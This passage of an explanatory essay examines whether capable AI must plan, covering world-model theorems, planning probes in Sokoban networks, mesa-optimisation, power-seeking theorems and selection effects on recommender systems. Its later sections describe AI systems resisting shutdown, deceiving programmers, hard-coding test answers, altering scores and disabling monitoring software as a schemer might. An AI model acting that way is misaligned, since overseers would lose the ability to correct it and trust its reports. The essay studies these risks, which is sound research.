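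The table's size is a practical difficulty. In an environment with 20 states, there are 3.2 million ways to list five destinations in order, and there are far more goals that include alternatives. A complete model of an environment with 20 states and five actions needs only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. A system with limited memory that handles most of the goals therefore probably has to compute its answers from something much smaller than the table. This is a good reason to expect a usable model, but it depends on limited memory, which is not an assumption of the theorems.

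There are also shortcuts between a full table and a full model. An agent could store a separate habit for reaching each destination and use the habits one after another. This would let it reach any list of destinations without estimating how likely any single step is to succeed.

#### An agent that moves at random

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the theorem's goals are odd because they have no deadline. In an environment where every state is reachable from every other, an agent that wanders at random will eventually get back to the icy square, so wandering is as good as walking straight there. A perfect agent could press the right button and then move at random, as long as it tried the step whenever it reached the square (in one version of the proof, even this is unnecessary). The only reasoning it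 needs is the arithmetic behind its first choice. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick.

This weakens the link between the theorem and ordinary competence. Walking to the kitchen efficiently requires knowing how places connect, whereas the theorem's goals mostly require knowing the odds and are designed to reveal them. A system could be useful for a wide range of ordinary tasks but poor at these goals, in which case the theorem would imply little about it.

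The same paper also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every choice and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot might have to choose between succeeding at the icy step several times in a row and failing once. If the probability of success is 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, which is more than the 0.3 for one failure, but four in a row have a probability of only 0.240. A perfect agent will therefore prefer three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the probability of success lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

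The proof also works for an agent that can't see which state it is in. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that observed nothing useful would not need to know anything about the world.

#### What the tasks never test

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces good performance on every goal with good performance on average, which is closer to how people train and test real systems. The agent bets on whether a certain observation would follow a certain series of actions. If the observation has a probability of 0.8, a right bet wins 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. An agent that bets wrongly with probability w then falls short of the best possible result by a fraction

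(0.8 − 0.2) × w / 0.8 = 0.75 × w.

If its shortfall on such bets averages 3%, it bets wrongly only 4% of the time.

Good betting also requires memory. Suppose two past sequences of events end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet badly after at least one. So an agent with low average losses must usually remember such sequences differently.

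But the agent need not know any more than the bets require. The best bet is the same whether a probability is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that simple bets are not generally enough to recover the probabilities. The observer has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different odds and see where the agent's preference changes. In general, no theorem can show that an agent distinguishes between situations if its goals never require it to. During training, for example, the CoinRun agent never had to distinguish running right from going to the coin.

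Researchers sometimes cite these results without such qualifications. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about a language model that simulates the environments AI agents work in, cites a 2025 proof as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". This is reasonable if "world model" means information that the agent's behaviour encodes. The proof doesn't show that a general agent needs a simulator, or that it compares simulated futures before it acts.

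### What to look for inside a network

Whether a system uses a model is a question about its internal workings. Li and colleagues propose criteria for answering it in neural networks. A network contains a model of some part of the world if a simple function, called a probe, can read the state of that part from the network's internal activity. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one might do the modelling itself. The network has learned the model only if an equally simple function could not read that state directly from the input.

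Even if a network's internal activity contains information about the state of the world, the network may not use it. To test this, researchers change the activity so that it represents a different state and see whether the output changes to match. *Robust agents learn causal world models* cites an experiment of this kind on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. The state of the board could be read from the network's activity. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, even for some positions that could not have occurred in its training games.

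Good performance alone does not meet these criteria. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves so far, and that it would be unhelpful to call this a model of the game. However, their criteria concern only the present state of the world, and a planner also has to represent what its actions would change.

#### Planning in Sokoban

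Sokoban is a puzzle game in which planning helps. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner may make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used model-free reinforcement learning to train networks on hundreds of thousands of Sokoban levels, without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. Their best design, which passed information through the same layers several times before each move, solved nearly all new levels of ordinary difficulty. It solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it extra time to compute. A simple set of reflexes would gain nothing from waiting, so the network may have been planning. But the extra time might have helped in some other way, such as by giving the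 network longer to take in the layout.

Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained simple probes to read, for each square of the warehouse, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could often read these directions long before the moves took place. The planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network tended to replace it with another.

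Bush and colleagues also altered these plans, because the probes alone would not prove that the network acts on them. They made levels with a short route and a longer one, then added activity representing a plan to take the longer route. The network usually took the longer route, though it would normally have chosen the short one.

This is good evidence of planning, because a route for a box represents what the player's pushes will do, and changing the route changes the player's moves. It is consistent with the earlier findings about the chess network Leela. It is less clear whether the Sokoban network compares complete plans by how well each would turn out. Guez and colleagues chose a design well suited to planning on a grid, so the result does not show how often ordinary networks learn to plan.

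Nevertheless, it shows that "model-free" describes only how the network learned. Rewards strengthened whatever computations led to solved levels, and these came to include a form of planning.

#### A street map that does not fit together

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, reports a contrasting result from language models trained on sequences of turns through the streets of Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, a model had to produce a route one turn at a time. Almost every turn it proposed was possible, and a model trained on shortest routes nearly always reached the destination.

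The researchers then added detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with another possible one at random points and letting the network continue. With a detour at only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have found another way.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes. It contained many streets that do not exist, including physically impossible ones that jumped over others to connect distant places. Yet a probe could usually read the car's current location from the network's activity. A planner needs both the car's location and a consistent record of where the streets lead, but the network seems to have tracked the location without such a record.

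This does not contradict the theorems. Continuing a typical route is a narrow task, and a network that fails after a detour lacks the broad competence that the theorems assume. The study is evidence against the common practice of inferring a world model from a high score on familiar tasks. It also supports Nayebi's point about variety. A network trained on random walks through the city, which visit many more combinations of streets, handled detours much better than the network trained on shortest routes.

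### Whether selection tends to produce planners

If broad competence usually needs a model, and selection favours competence, then selection might tend to turn pseudoconsequentialists into consequentialists. Arbital suggests that consequentialism may be "a convergent or default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough". Its only example is natural selection, which produced humans. From this it infers that optimising any part of a machine intelligence hard enough might produce explicit planning somewhere inside it.

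The most detailed account of how this could happen is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is a search of this kind over possible networks. If it finds a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. Their definition of an optimiser is close to consequentialist cognition, although a search can score its candidates without forecasting their effects.

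#### When a learned search pays

Hubinger and colleagues give a rough formula for when training should favour such a network. Suppose that training can apply a total amount P of selection, and that the network has to deal with N kinds of situation. Selection could shape a separate response to each kind, which gives each one P / N. Or it could spend an amount f(x) on producing a general search procedure that contributes x in every situation, and divide the rest. Each situation then gets

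(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For illustration, let P be 1,000 and let f(x) be 5x², so that better search procedures are increasingly hard to find. With ten kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 100.5, barely more than the 100 available without search. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 10, which gives 15, compared with 10 without search. A general procedure adds little to separate responses when there are few kinds of situation, but it is worth the share of P it uses when there are many, because it helps in all of them.

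The formula probably exaggerates the advantage, because it assumes that what the network learns for one kind of situation is useless for the others. Real networks share features between tasks, so they can become fairly general without a search. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss other conditions that affect whether training produces a search. A search procedure may be simpler to describe than a long list of responses, which makes it more likely if training is biased towards simple networks. But it takes time to run, so training that penalises slow networks makes it less likely. Training must also be able to reach it through small changes, most of which must improve performance.

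On this account, the variety of the tasks matters at least as much as the strength of the selection. Arbital's phrase "hard enough" leaves out variety. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept populations of *E. coli* in flasks of sugar solution for more than 75,000 generations, roughly comparable to the number of human generations since the genus *Homo* appeared. The bacteria have become much better at growing in the flasks, but no one expects them to start planning, because they had no brains to begin with and life in a flask offers almost nothing to plan for.

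#### Arguing from one case

The history of life is only weak evidence that selection *tends* to produce planners. Selection has acted on the ancestors of millions of other species for as long as it has acted on ours, and plants, fungi and bacteria have thrived without planning.

Human evolution, our one example, proves that selection can produce explicit planners, but it does little to show how likely this is. Only a planner could ask the question, so even if planners evolved on just one planet in a million, everyone who asked would still find an example in their own planet's history.

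Other animals may supply further cases. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues reported an experiment with western scrub jays, which store food. The jays learned that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. When they unexpectedly received nuts in the evening, they stored more of them in the room without breakfast. Critics have replied that the birds might just have associated that room with hunger. If the jays did plan, the ability may have evolved separately in birds and mammals, whose last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. But both groups inherited brains that could already learn, so birds and mammals are not fully independent examples.

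Training could also be less likely than evolution to produce planners. A human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify a response to every situation a person will meet, so evolution had to produce brains that work out many of their responses during life. Training sets a network's connections directly, and a network with a trillion connections, at two bytes each, can hold about two terabytes. It has much more room for stored responses, and so less need for a general procedure to work them out.

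Experiments on neural networks are more direct evidence than the history of life. The Sokoban network and Leela show that training can produce look-ahead that nobody programmed, in far less time than evolution took. Both learned games in which some bad moves can't be undone and new positions keep arising, so stored responses would not have been enough. The Pong networks were also trained extensively, but they could play ordinary Pong adequately by watching their opponent's paddle.

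## Whether systems without forecasts are safer

A robot that delivers parcels can't do its job once someone switches it off, and neither can one that cleans floors, so avoiding the off switch would help with almost any goal. Arbital lists resisting shutdown, building further agents and deceiving the programmers as instrumental strategies, which help with many different final goals. A planner can discover such a strategy by forecasting its effects. A system that makes no forecasts can't discover one this way, so it may seem much safer.

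Arbital is less reassuring. On its account, reasoning about instrumental strategies generally relies on "at least pseudoconsequentialism", which suggests that systems without forecasts could use them too. The page explains this only briefly, but the argument about the rat and the lever can be adapted to support it:

1. Some strategies help with many different goals.
2. Selection keeps behaviour that has helped.
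3. Training gave the system chances to use one of these strategies, and using it helped.
4. Behaviour that training strengthened carries over to new situations.
5. Therefore the system will use the strategy after training, without forecasting what it will achieve.

### Strategies that help with many goals

Several theorems support the first premise. Alex Turner and colleagues proved one of the best known in 2021. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it turns left, someone switches it off. If it turns right, it can go to any of three rooms. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so we treat the value of each of the four outcomes as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that turning right is best is 3/4. With 99 rooms on the right, it is 99%.

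This result concerns the best policies for randomly chosen goals, but engineers don't choose goals at random, and training often stops short of the best policy. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines how such theorems bear on the danger from AI. He describes the underlying idea as the claim that many kinds of agent will find power useful for their goals, and will *therefore* pursue it. Even if power is useful, it doesn't follow that every system will pursue it. A planner can pursue power because it forecasts that power will be useful, but a system without forecasts needs a history in which pursuing power was rewarded.

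In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual case for expecting AI to disempower humanity needs a strong version of the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and that none of the claim's leading defences establishes that version. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, partly because it isn't always clear which of two options gives more power. For example, a large fortune is more useful than a circle of loyal friends for some goals and less useful for others.

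These doubts matter less for the argument above, because its first premise need only be that some strategy, such as saving up ammunition in a video game, helped with most of the tasks in training. With this weaker premise, the conclusion covers only the strategies that training rewarded.

The second premise also needs qualifying, because selection favours a strategy only if it does better than the alternatives. A delivery robot that hides from the engineer who has the off switch will earn more reward only if the extra deliveries outweigh the time spent hiding and any penalty for being caught.

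### Strategies that nobody practised

The third premise marks the main difference from a planner. If no robot in training met an off switch, training cannot have strengthened any way of avoiding one, but a planner that learns what the switch does could work out how to avoid it on its first day.

Selection also has trouble finding strategies that involve several unusual steps. Suppose a strategy requires five particular actions in a row, and the policy takes each of them 1% of the time. The full sequence then occurs by chance once in ten billion attempts. If each training run offers one opportunity, a million runs have about one chance in 10,000 of including it. Selection could still build up the strategy gradually if the first steps were useful by themselves. Otherwise, only a system that can predict the result is likely to find it.

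The difference also affects what happens when engineers block a harmful strategy. Arbital warns that the next-best route to the same future is often very similar to the blocked one, so a planner may switch to it. For example, if the engineers lock the cupboard where the robot hides, a planner may hide behind the door. A frozen policy that makes no forecasts would keep going to the locked cupboard. But if training continues, ordinary variation in the robot's behaviour may eventually take it behind the door, and selection will then strengthen that behaviour too.

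A language model may use a dangerous strategy even if its reinforcement training never rewarded one. Language models first learn to imitate text that people wrote, and people have written a great deal about gaining power and avoiding detection, so a model may repeat a strategy that worked for somebody else.

The fourth premise is sometimes true even when the strategy has stopped being useful. In one of the video games described earlier, agents that had learned to open chests when keys were scarce went on collecting keys they didn't need. Collecting keys is a simple case of gaining resources, and nothing suggests that the agents forecast how they would use the keys. It was also rather harmless, because it took time they could have spent on chests. A planner trying to open chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

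Some writers would call a system like this a consequentialist if it were better at gathering resources. *Consequentialists*, an essay giving its author's understanding of Yudkowsky's view, applies the word to any physical structure that steadily accumulates resources, which it describes as a coherent set of reflexes. This usage obscures how the system works, but it is a fair reminder that people can lose control of resources to a system that never forecast the loss.

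### A short-sighted learner that invests

Selection can also reward a system for changing the situations it will meet later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses programs that recommend news articles. A program scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting its users, which is usually all its designers want, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

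To study this, they used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own past. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| Previous round | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning method to count only the current round's reward, so a program that learned as intended would defect.

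Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward in the last round of the interval. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 and one that always defects scores −1/2, so the outer loop favours cooperators even though each learner's own training pushes it towards defecting.

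The learners often cooperated when populations were large and copying was frequent. A large population is more likely to include an exceptional cooperator, and frequent copying gives the outer loop more chances to spread that learner.

This happened even when the outer loop made copies after every round, so that its horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five cooperators, one of which starts to defect. In its first round the defector earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it defected the round before. If we follow the example further and ignore the learners' own training, defection never spreads beyond two of the five and disappears after the fifth round, because defectors do well only while they still benefit from earlier cooperation.

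Like natural selection, the outer loop contains no forecast. Yet the resulting programs gave up reward in each round and did better later because of it. Designers therefore can't rely on a short-sighted learning rule to produce a short-sighted system if another process selects among the learners.

Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In one, the outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement learning method, which also produced cooperation, but only when it maximised the total reward over more than one round. The other used a Q-learning program that had no outer loop and counted only immediate reward, yet it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Apparently this was because a program that has settled into cooperating usually earns 0 and one that has settled into defecting usually earns −1/2, so the program's average rewards partly reflect the long-run results of the two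 habits. But it cooperated only when the experimenters gave it a false record of a defection that turned out badly and started it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

A prediction task had a similar trap. A program had to guess two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best guess in any one round was 0 for both. But guessing more than 0.5 for the first number removed the randomness from the second in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first reduces this to about 1.25, because the error on the second falls to 0. Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, but training with an outer loop often did.

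#### News and its readers

The same paper describes a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the program showed a user an article, that type of user became more interested in its topic. Users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The researchers compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

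With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but the users also changed faster and their interests changed more. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually all one type of user. An accurate program might change its users more simply because it shows them more of what they like, so it is fairer to compare programs of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, programs trained with the outer loop still changed their users more, though at low accuracy they changed them less.

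Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality, and they built the effects on users into it. The result is evidence about what an outer loop adds to such effects, but little evidence about how large the effects are on a real news site.

They also tested a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that cooperating benefits whichever learner takes its place. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every round it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in the news simulation, where the audiences in different copies grew different and a learner might need to behave differently in each.

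Commercial systems can have outer loops that nobody designed as such. Suppose a company tries several versions of its recommendation program each month and keeps the one with the most clicks. None of the versions needs to predict how readers will change, and the managers may not think about it either. But a version that makes readers easier to please will tend to get the most clicks and be kept.

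### Three motives behind the same behaviour

AI alignment researchers have recently proposed a way to think about such selection in more capable systems, the behavioural selection model. It starts from the patterns of thought that might drive an AI system's actions. A pattern is more likely to survive training, and to influence what the system does when people use it, if the actions it leads to cause it to survive. The model identifies three main kinds of motive that could do well:

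- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something closely connected with it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, and aim at being selected because it would give them power to pursue that goal later.
- Kludges have a collection of aims that happened to go with being selected in training, such as passing tests and pleasing users.

Suppose training rewards a program for writing code that passes certain tests, and the code can pass by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. If the graders don't notice, all three motives favour storing the answers: the fitness-seeker does it for the reward, the schemer to reach a position of influence, and the kludge because passing tests is one of its aims. Since the behaviour is the same, selection can't favour one motive over another, just as it couldn't favour going to the coin over running right in CoinRun.

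After training, the developers give the program access to a company's computers. A fitness-seeker might look for a way to alter its recorded scores. A schemer might disable the monitoring software or try to influence how the developers train their next model. A kludge would probably keep storing answers whenever it saw a test, but it would be less likely to try actions so unlike those it took in training. Cheating in training is therefore ambiguous evidence about what a system will do later.

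A pseudoconsequentialist would look most like a kludge. Unlike a pseudoconsequentialist, though, a kludge may plan carefully how to please a user. Fitness-seekers and schemers depend more on forecasts, because they have to work out which actions lead to selection or power in unfamiliar circumstances.

The model doesn't establish which motive training is most likely to produce. If varied tasks favour planning, they might also favour a single flexible aim over many specialised ones. The model also leaves out any changes a system makes to its own motives by thinking about them, which could matter more than selection. Culture may be another omission. Natural selection gave people a desire for status, but culture strongly influences whether they seek it through wealth, learning or holiness. AI systems that share ideas and remember them for long periods might change in a similar way after training.

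### Shaped cognition

In early 2026, a disagreement about power-seeking centred on whether future AI systems will be planners at all. It began with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The essay is about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects the argument that such systems will inevitably seek power. He thinks this argument relies on a hidden assumption that they will pursue one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way.

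In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader defended this view with the example of a programming agent. A consequentialist agent would consider which actions are most likely to get the software written, and might notice that taking over the world is one of them. An agent with "shaped cognition" does the kinds of things that led to good code in training. It might fully understand the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, like a person who finds an argument sound but is not moved by it.

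The same reader pointed out that human experts often work this way. Beginners reason laboriously about consequences and make many mistakes, while experts tend to see the right move at once. But people could not have reached the moon without planning, and even expert habits include some local reasoning about results. The reader thought that language models mostly rely on shaped cognition and that much more capable systems could too, but would not have risked building such a system on this argument alone.

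A critic replied that the nature of present systems hardly matters. Strong competition, with few rules and potentially enormous success, rewards whoever finds the most effective means. If one developer builds a useful system that does not seek power, another can build a more powerful one that does. The critic granted that ordinary training might not produce consequentialists for a while.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the defence is about what a particular kind of training produces and the reply is about what would win in the long run. The defender distinguished the danger that reckless people will build a dangerous system from the claim that every capable system is dangerous.

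The reply also relies on selection, so it has the same limits as other selection arguments. Competition among companies favours products that customers buy and regulators allow. A programming agent that tried to seize its customers' servers would lose sales if they found out, even if it were very effective at some tasks. Competition would therefore favour concealed or delayed power-seeking more than open power-seeking. In wars, or among criminals, the penalties for open power-seeking may be much weaker.

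Another participant suggested that the answer depends on how soon and how clearly feedback follows an action. Imitation and habit work well when feedback is quick, but a system gains more from reasoning about consequences when feedback comes months later and could have many causes. If so, running a business for a year is more likely to favour planners than completing sentences is. This seems plausible, though natural selection has linked eating nuts in autumn to having offspring months later without making squirrels plan, using far more trials than any company is likely to have.

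Somebody could also build a planner that excludes certain strategies. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue, describes an agent that has ruled out every plan for gaining control of more GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. This rule overrides the agent's other reasoning. One objection is that training will select against such an agent, and another is that the agent will drop the rule when it reflects on itself.

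The first objection is strong only if breaking the rule earns more reward in training. If the tasks never offer extra chips, or the graders reliably punish taking them, selection does not favour removing the rule. The second objection depends on the agent's goals. An agent may look for a way round the rule if it treats the rule as an obstacle to its real goal, but it has no such motive if it values keeping the rule.

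#### Agents that write out plans

Current language-model agents are often partly consequentialist and partly pseudoconsequentialist. An agent asked to repair a program may write a list of steps, predict that changing one function will break another, and choose a different change. The prediction is an explicit forecast, and if it affects the choice, the agent is a consequentialist about that repair. But the agent's tendency to write plans, and its sense of which plans look promising, come from imitation and reinforcement.

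The third premise gives much less protection here. An agent that can write down what would happen if someone deleted its instructions could try to prevent the deletion without having practised doing so. Shaped habits may still determine which possibilities it considers and which ones it acts on. A written plan can also mislead, because an agent may choose an action out of habit and write a justification that had no effect on the choice. A researcher could check whether the forecast matters by altering it and seeing if the action changes, as in the Sokoban experiment.

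### Leaving consequentialism out

If forecasts make AI more dangerous, an obvious response is to build systems that don't choose actions by their results. Arbital discusses two such proposals, an oracle that only answers questions and an imitator that copies what a particular person would do.

An oracle can't send an email or buy a factory, which removes many ways to do harm. But in many proposals, people ask the oracle for a plan and then carry it out. If the oracle searches for a plan that would work, it is still choosing actions by their predicted effects, even though people perform them. The plan could also include steps whose real purpose its readers don't understand.

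An oracle that makes no plans may still learn to influence events. Suppose it publishes forecasts of share prices and is rewarded in training when they come true. A forecast that a share will rise may lead people to buy it, which raises the price. Training could then favour forecasts that fulfil themselves, even though the oracle doesn't model why they come true. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads before the outcome is known, so that influencing readers can't increase its reward. The drawback is that some questions must be set aside for training, and nobody can use the answers to them.

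Imitation has a different advantage. If a careful programmer would not take control of the company's servers, a perfect imitator would not either. But an imperfect imitator learns from examples, and the programmer may never have had an opportunity to take control of the servers, so the imitator's behaviour in that situation would depend on what it had learned from others. Evidence from the chess network Leela suggests that copying a planner on new problems may also require some looking ahead. Developers who want a system more skilled than the programmer are likely to add reinforcement learning, which again selects behaviour by its results.

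How much usefulness a system loses by not forecasting varies a great deal between tasks. A program that transcribes speech has little need to forecast what its transcripts will lead to, so it loses almost nothing. Designing a new kind of spacecraft requires predicting how the design will behave, because there are no past successes to repeat and each failure is expensive. If engineers make all the predictions themselves, they lose much of the help they wanted from the machine.

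Forecasts can also make a system safer. A delivery robot that learned to hurry because doing so earned reward will hurry past a playground, unless training also taught it to slow down near children. A planner that values the children's safety can predict an accident of a kind it has never encountered. Without the ability to forecast, it could avoid that accident only if it had already learned a suitable habit.

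Arbital warns that some attempts to remove consequentialism may face an unresolvable conflict between safety and usefulness, but it doesn't regard all such research as hopeless. Having an oracle propose a plan for people to carry out is still an improvement over letting a machine act alone, provided that people can check the plan. Engineers can test a proposed bridge design on a computer before anyone builds it, but a twenty-year plan for a national economy would be much harder to check.
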